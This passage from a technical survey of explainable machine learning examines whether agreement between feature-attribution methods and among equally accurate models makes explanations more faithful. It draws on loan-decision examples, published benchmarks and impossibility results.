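| LSTM, SST | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| LSTM, TREC | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| DistilBERT, SUBJ | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
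| DistilBERT, SST | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DistilBERT, TREC | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Tying raised agreement in all eight cases, whether measured by linear correlation or by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Conicity produced the largest gain, from 0.52 to 0.98, but was less reliable. It lowered agreement for the LSTM on IMDB and made almost no difference for DistilBERT on SST and TREC.

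The DistilBERT results are better evidence than the LSTM results. On the LSTM, DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant already had a correlation of 1.00 on every dataset, so the average in effect counts DeepLIFT twice. The study also left out LIME because it was too slow to run on every test example. The four methods it tested all pass gradients or contributions back through the network, and it is unclear whether tying would bring LIME closer to them.

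F1 fell by at most three points, partly because Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that kept F1 within three points of the unpenalised network on validation data. They measured agreement after the last pass through the training data and F1 after the best one, so the agreement and F1 figures may come from different stages of training.

Tying changes the model, as PEAR does, so it cannot resolve a conflict between explanations of the original model. But the network is not trained on agreement itself, so agreement is a somewhat more independent check. Jukić and colleagues caution that treating agreement as a sign of faithfulness assumes that most of the methods are close to the truth, which they could not verify. They still think agreement adds credibility when other tests support it.

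### Lower agreement on easy examples

One would expect attribution methods to agree most when the right answer is obvious. Jukić and colleagues found the opposite. They called an example easy if the network classified it correctly after all five passes through the training data, ambiguous if it did so after two or three, and hard if it never did. These are the average Pearson correlations before and after tying:

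| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.28 → 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| SST | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.36 → 0.63 | 0.30 → 0.55 |
| TREC | 0.33 → 0.49 | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.40 |
| IMDB | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.42 → 0.59 | 0.36 → 0.51 |

They attribute this to the network's function being too smooth around easy examples. A glowing film review may contain ten words that would each be enough to classify it as positive, so changing any one of them barely affects the prediction and gradient-based methods have little to measure. Near an ambiguous review, a small change can reverse the prediction, so the important words stand out. In support, they found that the sentence's internal representation responded less to changes in the embeddings when the network was more confident (a correlation of −0.39).

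Smoothness is probably not the whole explanation. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with a baseline, so they can give a word credit even where the function is flat. Smoothness also doesn't easily explain the effect of tying. On SUBJ, tying removed the correlation between smoothness and how much the network's confidence varied during training (from 0.45 to 0.00). If smoothness caused the difference in agreement, that difference should have shrunk too, but it rose from 0.20 to 0.22.

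The ten sufficient words may matter more than the smoothness. If a loan applicant has a high income, no debt and a perfect payment record, and any two of these would have been enough for approval, attribution methods can divide the importance among the three in many ways. A bank therefore should not assume that the explanations of its clearest decisions are the most reliable.

### The Rashomon set

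A Rashomon set contains all the models that predict about equally well on the same task. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $M^*$ is a well-trained reference model with loss $L(M^*)$, the set is

$$\mathcal{M}_\epsilon=\{M : L(M)\le(1+\epsilon)\,L(M^*)\}.$$

With a reference loss of 0.40 and $\epsilon$ at 0.05, it includes every model with a loss of up to 0.42.

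Models that perform almost equally well are easy to find. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of scene understanding, trained 100 ensembles of boosted trees that differed only through randomness in training, and all performed within 2% of one another. The choice among such models can also affect how much attribution methods conflict. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) ranked pairs of methods by how much they disagreed on each of many models, and some pairs were at the top of the ranking for some models and at the bottom for others.

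### How EXAGREE searches the set

*EXAGREE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this variety to satisfy a stakeholder, such as a loan officer, who has a particular feature ranking in mind. It searches for the model whose ranking is closest to the stakeholder's. This method aims for agreement between a model and a person, so two attribution methods can still conflict on the selected model.

The first stage samples variations of one trained model. Each variation adds a mask, a layer that adjusts the features before they reach the original model. EXAGREE keeps the masks that raise the loss by no more than 5%. For each of these, it computes permutation importance, here the increase in loss when unrelated values replace a feature. It then trains a small neural network to predict the importances from the mask, which gives the second stage a fast approximation with usable gradients.

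The second stage adjusts 50 masks at once. It converts the predicted importances to soft ranks, as PEAR does, and changes the masks to raise the Spearman correlation with the stakeholder's ranking. Other loss terms encourage variety among the masks and agreement with any signs the stakeholder specified. EXAGREE then computes the real importances of the masks that stayed within the loss limit.

The importances describe the whole dataset, so EXAGREE can look for a model that generally ranks late payments first, but not one that does so for a particular applicant. Some rankings are also impossible. For example, if income has an importance of at most 0.2 in every model in the set and late payments have at least 0.3, no model in the set will rank income first.

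Stakeholders can state their expectations in ordinary language, and a language model converts them into a ranking. In the published demonstration, the match with the user's ranking rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

### What EXAGREE's scores measure

Li and colleagues define three scores, all Spearman correlations:

- Plausibility compares the explanation with the stakeholder's ranking.
- Faithfulness compares the explanation with the true ranking of the reference model.
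- Stakeholder-machine agreement compares the stakeholder's ranking with the true ranking of the reference model.

If the stakeholder-machine agreement is below 1, no explanation can score 1 on both plausibility and faithfulness.

The faithfulness score wrongly compares explanations of the replacement model with the original model. Suppose the bank's original model relies mainly on debt, and EXAGREE replaces it with one that relies mainly on late payments. An explanation that correctly puts late payments first would lose points, while one that wrongly puts debt first could get full marks. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of fixed reference rankings, which reward the same explanation for every model even though explanations should show how equally accurate models differ.

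Li and colleagues tested EXAGREE on six datasets without human participants. In the main experiments, they used the coefficients of a logistic regression in place of the stakeholder's ranking. The table shows how well permutation importance matched that ranking before and after the search. The search started from a neural network in the first pair of columns and from the logistic regression itself in the second.

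| Dataset | Network | Selected model | Logistic regression | Selected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| German Credit | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| HELOC | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The gains range from 0.01 to 0.19 for networks and from zero to 0.12 for logistic regression. Li and colleagues report much larger gains, up to 0.43 for networks and 0.51 for logistic regression, because they compare the selected model with the average of several baselines, including a random ranking. Even with that comparison, their printed scores for logistic regression give a gain of at most 0.45, not 0.51.

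The search was also unnecessary for logistic regression, because the plain gradient of the original model already put every pair of features in the same order as the coefficients on all six datasets. On German Credit, the selected model's permutation importances matched that order for only 78% of pairs. The network results are more relevant. They show a useful improvement on Give Me Some Credit and German Credit, although 0.25 is still a poor match.

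### When matching expectations is legitimate

A bank can have good reasons to choose between models by the features they rely on. Suppose it has two equally accurate models, one that relies mainly on late payments and one that relies mainly on account age. The bank may reasonably prefer the first, because applicants have some control over late payments, while young applicants cannot have old accounts. The choice is legitimate if the bank states this criterion in advance, uses the selected model for its decisions, and confirms that changing an applicant's late payments changes the model's output.

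Choosing a model because its explanation matches a target ranking selects for plausibility alone when that ranking is only what a loan officer finds convincing. The officer then gets a familiar explanation and learns nothing about whether the original model had found an unexpected pattern or made a mistake. Loosening the accuracy requirement makes this worse. When Li and colleagues raised the tolerance $\epsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.2 on synthetic data, the selected models generally came closer to the requested top features.

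Another danger of searching many models is that, if the importance estimates contain errors, the best match will often be a model whose errors happen to bring its estimates closer to the desired ones. The bank can check for this by recomputing the importances on new data with an attribution method that the search did not use.

In the worst case, a model's explanations look right while its decisions depend on something else. Rawal and colleagues reproduced an attack with models that decide by race or gender but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP create. LIME or SHAP then reports a harmless feature as the most important. On real cases, these models make almost the same predictions as an openly discriminatory model, so they belong to the same Rashomon set. Li and colleagues do not build such models, but their search might not reject one, because it is guided by permutation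 importance, which also relies on unrealistic combinations of values.

Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE that uses only real cases. It takes an explanation's top features, finds the cases most similar on those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the original case. AXE scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones in all ten of their tests, while two metrics based on altering features failed half the time. However, a feature that closely tracks race could score nearly as well on AXE as race itself.

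People can also deliberately search for a model with a convenient explanation. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) name this practice after p-hacking, which means trying many analyses until one gives a significant result. They started with a standard random forest on each of 23 datasets. For 15 of them, an automated search took less than an hour to find a model that performed at least as well but didn't rank the forest's most important feature in its top three. They present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice.

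X-hacking depends on features that carry overlapping information, such as income and spending, because importance can shift from one to the other without the model losing accuracy. Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers detect it by training many reasonable models and checking whether the reported importance is extreme compared with theirs. They also recommend registering the analysis plan in advance. A bank that uses EXAGREE honestly could adopt both safeguards, since outsiders would otherwise find it hard to tell its search from X-hacking.

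### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even without a deliberate search, the choice of model affects the explanation. To measure how much, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (March 2026) trained a logistic regression and four kinds of tree ensemble on 24 datasets. It kept the test cases that all five models put in the same class and compared the models' SHAP values in 93,510 pairs of explanations.

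In 76.8% of the pairs, the two models differed on at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they had none in common. Even a swap between the third and fourth features counts as a difference, so the first figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is. Two sets of three features picked at random from 20 would differ 99.9% of the time and have nothing in common about 60% of the time. The models therefore agreed far more than they would by chance, but an applicant would still often get a different list of main reasons from another model.

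Spearman correlations between feature attributions averaged 0.68 for two tree ensembles and 0.42 for a tree ensemble and logistic regression. The study attributes the difference to interactions, which trees can represent and linear models cannot. For example, the SHAP value of income depends only on income in a linear model, but can also depend on account age in a tree ensemble. For the same COMPAS defendants, the main reason given for a high-risk prediction was prior convictions with a tree ensemble and age with logistic regression.

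There are several reasons to think the study overstates the effect of model type:

- The models are not quite equally accurate. Logistic regression averaged 79.2% and XGBoost 82.7%, so logistic regression made about a fifth more errors.
- The models agree on the class but not necessarily on the probability. One may give an applicant a 51% chance of repayment and another 99%, and their SHAP values then explain different outputs.
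- The study used TreeSHAP for the tree ensembles and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. When it used LIME for all of them, on five datasets, the gap between the two averages was only 0.08 instead of 0.26. LIME's linear approximations may hide some real differences, but part of the original gap may come from the two versions of SHAP.

The study's main evidence against randomness in training as the cause is also weak. It retrained XGBoost with different random seeds and got a correlation of exactly 1.000, but XGBoost does no random sampling with its default settings, so the retrained models were probably identical. Neural networks did vary, with an average correlation of 0.55 between two of them, barely above the 0.51 between a neural network and a model of another type. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) concludes that researchers still do not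 understand well how randomness in training affects agreement between explanations.

### Choosing a model by its explanations

A bank that picks a type of model for its accuracy is also partly choosing the reasons its applicants will receive. To compare candidate models by their explanations, it should use the same attribution method, model output and background data for each. Otherwise it may prefer one model because the settings differed.

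The March 2026 study also proposes a reliability score for each case, which is the average Spearman correlation between the SHAP values of $k$ models that make the same prediction:

$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\big(\phi_{M_i}(x),\phi_{M_j}(x)\big).$$

When four models had a score above 0.7, their explanations agreed with a fifth model's 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. These thresholds were chosen on the same datasets, so they may work less well on others.

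The formula ranks signed values, which can hide important conflicts. Suppose the three lists in the loan example came from three models instead of three methods. Lists A and B rank the four features in the same order from most positive to most negative, even though they disagree on which feature has the largest magnitude and on the sign of late payments. The score for the three lists is 0.87, which counts as reliable, but ranking by magnitude gives 0.20. A bank should therefore calculate the score from magnitudes and check the signs separately.

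The study advises against treating any single explanation as definitive when the score is low. This is good advice for someone who wants to learn about borrowers in general, because *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that explanations matched the process that generated the data more closely when equally accurate models agreed. But a rejected applicant needs to know why the bank's own model rejected the application. A low score means that another model of similar accuracy might have rejected the same applicant for different reasons, which does not make the explanation of the bank's model wrong.

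## Whether agreement makes explanations more faithful

Averaging, consensus training and model selection can all produce explanations that agree. Agreement helps a loan applicant only if it makes the explanation more likely to be correct, and that depends mainly on whether the attribution methods make the same mistakes.

### When a majority beats a single method

Suppose three methods each give a sign for late payments, and each gets the sign right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the methods always err on the same applicants, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If each method is right 40% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse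 than using one method.

Someone who sees three matching signs needs a different number, the chance that a unanimous answer is right:

| Each method is right | Errors | Majority is right | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Independent | 78.4% | 92.7% |
| 70% | Identical | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | Independent | 35.2% | 22.9% |

Unanimous agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose three methods each pick the most important of four features, each is right 40% of the time, and their errors fall evenly and independently on the other three features. When all three agree, they are right 73% of the time, but only because their errors are scattered, so they rarely pick the same wrong feature.

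### Shared gradients, baselines and altered inputs

The errors of different attribution methods are closer to identical than to independent. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial combinations of feature values, so both can go wrong if the model behaves oddly on those combinations. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Gradient×Input all miss the importance of income when the model's output is flat around the applicant's income. An unrepresentative baseline can distort both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, although only Integrated Gradients uses gradients.

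Attribution methods can agree with one another and still fail to predict the direction of a feature's effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with the attributions. In the linear version of the experiment, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method gave the same result. Their scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects, but their correlation with the direction was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction. A vote would have gone three to one against the probe weights, even though they predicted direction better.

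Choosing less similar methods helps only up to a point. Methods that measure the same quantity usually share much of their computation, and therefore many of their errors. Less similar methods are more likely to err independently, but they often measure different quantities, so their results aren't directly comparable. A match between LIME and Integrated Gradients is still better evidence of faithfulness than a match between the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, because fewer shared flaws could explain it. Measuring how much better requires knowing how often each method is right, which in turn requires models whose correct attributions are known.

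### Agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient

Suppose that C is the faithful method in the loan example, so late payments were the main reason against approval. A and B have perfect feature agreement because they share the same top two features, income and debt, but both are wrong about the main reason. Agreement is therefore not sufficient for faithfulness. It is not necessary either, because C is faithful but shares only one of its top two features with each of the others. The mean magnitude, the average rank and the pairwise majority all put debt first, so a bank that followed any of them would tell the applicant to work on debt instead of late payments.

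Disagreement also doesn't prove that a method has failed. The gradient and the Shapley values conflicted on the two-feature credit model although both were correct. Bove and colleagues distinguish contradictory explanations from misleading ones and recommend checking faithfulness first. Low agreement isn't a reliable sign of a doubtful prediction either, since Jukić and colleagues found less agreement on the examples their network classified most easily.

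Agreement is even weaker evidence of faithfulness when someone has trained or selected for it. The random-feature test of PEAR ruled out agreement on pure noise, but not agreement on the wrong ranking of real features. People can also build models whose explanations agree but hide which features the model uses.

Requiring agreement across models can even make explanations less faithful. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable (the same for all equally good models) and complete (ordering every pair of features) at once. The core of the proof is that equally good models can rely on correlated features to different degrees. For example, if income and spending carry the same information, one model may rely more on income and another more on spending. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and spending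 first for the other, so it cannot be the same for both. A bank that insists on one full ranking for all its candidate models will therefore misdescribe some of them.

### Models with known coefficients

Researchers can check attributions for a logistic regression against its coefficients, which anyone can read. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) did this for six methods on up to 1,000 test cases per dataset. The table shows each method's Spearman correlation with the coefficients on HELOC, a credit dataset, and on the Adult income data. It also shows the prediction gap, a common faithfulness metric that measures how much the prediction changes when a little noise is added to the top-ranked features. Higher is better in every column.

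| Method | Correlation, HELOC | Gap, HELOC | Correlation, Adult | Gap, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 | 1.000 | 0.124 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.076 | 1.000 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | 1.000 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 | 0.876 | 0.126 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 | 0.319 | 0.062 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.291 | 0.046 | 0.215 | 0.062 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.043 |

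The benchmark compares SHAP values with the model's coefficients, which measure something different, so SHAP's very low score does not establish that it fails. A coefficient is a slope, whereas a SHAP value also depends on how far the applicant is from the average. The usual version of Integrated Gradients also includes a distance, so its perfect score suggests that Agarwal and colleagues left the distance out, as Schwarzschild and colleagues appear to have done.

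*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* instead takes the correct attribution for a linear model to be the coefficient times the feature's value. By that standard, Gradient×Input is perfect by definition and the plain gradient would usually do poorly. Both standards are reasonable, and the choice between them determines which methods score best.

The same applies to a vote. Three of the six methods rank the features almost exactly as the coefficients do and LIME comes close, so a majority would favour that ranking. A different selection of methods could reverse the result, as adding a near-copy of one method did in the loan example. Combining the methods could not have improved on the best one here, because its correlation was already 1.000.

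### Planted features

For more complicated models, researchers often generate the data themselves so that they know which features determine the outcome. But the model may have learned a different rule, especially if those features are correlated with others. The synthetic tests of Banegas-Luna and colleagues have this weakness.

Agarwal and colleagues designed a data generator to prevent this. It creates well-separated clusters of cases with independent features, and randomly picks how much each feature matters in each cluster, if at all. They prove that the most accurate model for such data must follow these feature weights. A real network only approximates this model, so the guarantee is weaker in practice. Loan data also rarely have the independent features that the generator creates.

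In *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems*, Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo (2020) come closest to testing combined and single-method explanations against a known answer. They generated data with chosen feature importances, trained several types of model, and combined permutation importance, SHAP and Integrated Gradients across all the models. They compared the result with the more common practice of using one attribution method on several models. Overall, the combination had 15% less error than existing methods.

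This is some evidence that combining importances helps identify which features matter in the data. It is weak evidence that combining would make a bank's explanation to an applicant more faithful, because the importances describe a whole dataset, the known answer describes the data, not a model, and the combination pools several models. The experiment also used features with little correlation, which removes one of the main causes of conflicting attributions.

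No published test seems to have compared combined explanations of single predictions with the best single method by checking both against what the model is known to compute. The successes of combined explanations have been measured with faithfulness metrics instead. Decker and colleagues, for example, achieved lower infidelity with optimised weights. OpenXAI already has the models, methods and coefficients needed to check explanations against a known answer. An informative test would use a model with known interactions, so that no method was perfect from the start, and would specify in advance which quantity counts as the answer.

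### Language models

The same gap exists for language models. The 2026 tests compare individual methods by removing words, and none seems to include a consensus explanation. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested attributions on models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. It checked whether the probability of the correct next word fell when the most important words were blanked out, and whether it held up when all the other words were blanked out instead. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) used similar tests on six language models, but with only seven prompts.

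*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations on text where it is known which words matter, but it uses BERT, a much older and smaller model. The researchers took 1,610 sentences from summaries of popular books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat" becomes male by changing "she" to "he" and "her" to "his". A classifier can identify the version from the changed words alone, so a correct explanation should highlight those words. The explanations did this better when the researchers had retrained more of BERT, particularly its word embeddings, even though the resulting models were about equally accurate.

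This known answer also describes the data, not the model. Wilming and colleagues trace attributions on other words to biases from BERT's original training. If BERT uses a word like "nurse" to guess gender, an explanation that highlights "nurse" is faithful but still scores lower, so a consensus that scored well on this benchmark could be hiding the bias.

### Metamorphic tests

Some tests avoid the need for a known answer by checking whether explanations and predictions change together as they should. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with an error within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for California Housing and 27 for Wine Quality. They explained each model with SHAP and LIME and counted how often five expectations failed:

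| Expectation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
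| Shifting a feature with a score near zero has no noticeable effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

LIME's results on the wine data show that explanations can agree almost perfectly and still be only moderately faithful. LIME gave all 27 models practically the same top feature for every wine. Yet in a fifth of cases, the feature it ranked highest affected the prediction no more than the one it ranked lowest. A random ranking would fail that check about half the time. Across all features, the correlation between LIME's scores and the measured effects was only 0.31. The agreement here is between models, but agreement between methods doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Spieker and colleagues cannot tell whether one feature dominated in every model or whether LIME obscured differences between them.

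Disagreement was not very informative either. When SHAP gave two models different top features, the models' sensitivities matched the difference only 24% of the time on housing and 34% on wine. If each model's sensitivity were a coin flip, the figure would be 25%. Many of the conflicts between equally good models may therefore come from SHAP rather than the models.

LIME's explanations agreed more across models than SHAP's and also correlated slightly better with the measured effects on both datasets (0.71 against 0.63 on housing, 0.31 against 0.29 on wine). This doesn't show that agreement improves faithfulness, because the tests shift one feature by a fixed amount, which is closer to the local slope that LIME estimates than to SHAP's comparison with a background sample. The tests also cover only 50 inputs per dataset.

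### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) make the mathematical case against relying on agreement. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. (This differs from the completeness of a ranking.) A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

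Suppose a user wants to know how the model responds when one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, and has two candidates in mind, such as a rising response and a falling one. The user applies some rule that looks only at the attribution. The rule's specificity is its chance of correctly accepting the first candidate when it is true, and its sensitivity is its chance of correctly choosing the second. Both are for the worst case over all the models that fit the candidate. The theorem says that for any complete and linear method and any such rule,

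$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin flip reaches exactly 1, so the user has no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the interval being studied. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to follow either candidate inside the interval and a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Moderately sized neural networks are rich enough, but linear models are not.

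A small example shows why the result holds. Suppose debt makes a separate contribution to the credit score, and two models assign these contributions, with straight lines between them:

| Debt | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

The applicant owes $20,000. In the background sample, half of the people owe nothing and half owe $60,000, so debt's average contribution is zero and SHAP gives debt an attribution of −0.2 under both models. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of no debt also gives −0.2 under both. But paying off $10,000 would raise the score by 0.1 under model 1 and lower it by 0.1 under model 2, so the applicant can't tell from the methods' agreement whether that payment would help.

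Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model in the class behaves that way while every complete and linear method gives the feature that score. Adding more such methods to a vote therefore cannot help.

The theorem is often stated too broadly. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a faithfulness-style criterion, and conclude that disagreement is no accident. But the theorem doesn't explain disagreement, and in the models used in its proof the complete and linear methods all agree. SHAP's −0.2 is the correct difference from the background sample, but the theorem shows that it can't be used to answer a question about small changes without further assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, SmoothGrad or the plain gradient, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove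 that the plain gradient can be used to answer such questions perfectly when the changes are small enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues also address whether the worst-case guarantee matters for ordinary models. For a very simple family of one-feature models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution contradicts the slope between 25% and 50% of the time under certain baselines.

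They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved single features by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether attributions predicted which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. This is good evidence that the problem affects ordinary networks, although each network contributed only 20 test cases.

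### Why faithfulness metrics don't settle the matter

Faithfulness metrics can conflict, as they did on the two-feature credit model, so even if agreement is poor evidence, measuring faithfulness directly may not settle which explanation to keep. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the features identified as important are removed, so a larger fall is better, while sufficiency measures the fall when only those features are kept, so a smaller fall is better.

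Suppose a model's rejection score adds 0.7 for high debt, late payments or both, and 0.2 for low income. An applicant with all three problems scores 0.9. Removing a feature means replacing its value with a good applicant's.

| Explanation | Fall when removed (comprehensiveness) | Fall when kept alone (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0 | 0.2 |
| Income | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Income ranks above debt on comprehensiveness because late payments alone are enough to keep the score at 0.7 when debt improves. Debt ranks higher on sufficiency because it produces most of the score by itself, and neither result is a measurement error.

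*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared three metrics on five tabular datasets by using them to rank up to 42 sets of explanations. These sets came from SHAP variants and Integrated Gradients (each with four baselines), random scores and, for linear models, the known answer. The first metric was the prediction gap. The second, ablation, alters features in order of importance and records how the model's performance falls. The third, bottleneck distance, measures agreement by comparing the overall shape of a method's explanations with the shapes from all the other methods. The study found little consensus among the three metrics.

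However, the study's list of the top three explanations is identical for ablation and the prediction gap on all five datasets, while bottleneck distance shares only 4 of its 15 top explanations with them. If the list is right, the two metrics that test the model rank the same explanations highest, and the metric based on agreement is the outlier. The list may contain a copying error, because it does not match the study's own tally of baselines.

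The study also tested the metrics on deliberately worsened explanations. It took the correct explanations of a logistic regression and assigned a growing share of them to the wrong cases. Only the ablation score worsened steadily. Bottleneck distance, which measures agreement, barely changed until more than half of the explanations were wrong. The study warns that if most of the candidate explanations are poor, bottleneck distance will probably select a poor one. The 40% case in the voting example illustrates the same problem.

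A single metric can also give conflicting results when its settings change. On a spam dataset with 57 features, the study used the prediction gap to compare baselines for Integrated Gradients. One baseline was best when the metric altered up to 11 features, another when it altered 12 to 41, and a third when it altered more. With one type of noise, random attributions did better on the metric than a real explanation. In the OpenXAI results, LIME had a slightly larger prediction gap on Adult than the methods that matched the coefficients almost exactly, so the metric put a less accurate ranking first.

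Metrics that remove features also create unrealistic inputs, as interventional Shapley values do, so part of the change in the model's output may reflect how it handles an impossible applicant. Blanking out words likewise gives a language model unrealistic text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to attribution methods that alter the input. SHAP and a removal metric may use the same unrealistic replacements, in which case a good faithfulness score partly reflects another shared error. Retraining the model without the feature avoids these inputs but tests a different model.

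Researchers have therefore begun to test the metrics. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Measuring this requires pairs whose correct order is known. The easiest way to get them is to pair real explanations with random ones, but a metric can rank those pairs correctly and still fail to show whether LIME or SHAP is more faithful.

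Faithfulness metrics also conflict on explanations written in ordinary language. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two such metrics to explanations that four language models wrote for a set of commonsense questions. The metrics gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

Even an accurate faithfulness metric would not show which explanation helps people most. In three practical tasks with image classifiers, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that some of the least useful attribution methods scored among the highest on a standard faithfulness metric.

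### Tying the metric to a decision

Conflicting metrics are less of a problem once someone specifies what the explanation is for. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on them, that they are enough to produce it, or that changing them would move the score by a stated amount. Each meaning requires a different metric, and the intended use can rule some out.

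The paper examines the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. These notices must give the principal reasons for the decision, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, calculated relative to an approved applicant, and used a strong applicant in their illustration. The paper argues instead for using an applicant close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the application fell short of the standard. One of the two examples in the official interpretation similarly compares the refused applicant with applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

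Even when the purpose of a notice is clear, Shapley values can leave out the changes that would help the applicant most. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But fixing either feature in the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either problem on the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

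Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another, so the lender has to choose a rule and defend it. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present and an applicant has both, fixing only one changes nothing, so both would get a score of zero.

For narrower questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly instead of interpreting attributions. They consider whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, for a model with a known limit on how steeply its output can change. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, so the approach suits a few features better than a whole image.

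The bank in the loan example could start with far fewer runs. If the applicant wants to know which single improvement would help most, the bank can choose a realistic better value for each of the four features and rerun the application four times, changing one feature each time. If late payments make the largest difference, C has the right top feature for this question, even though late payments are not in the top two for A or B.

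## Reporting what remains in dispute

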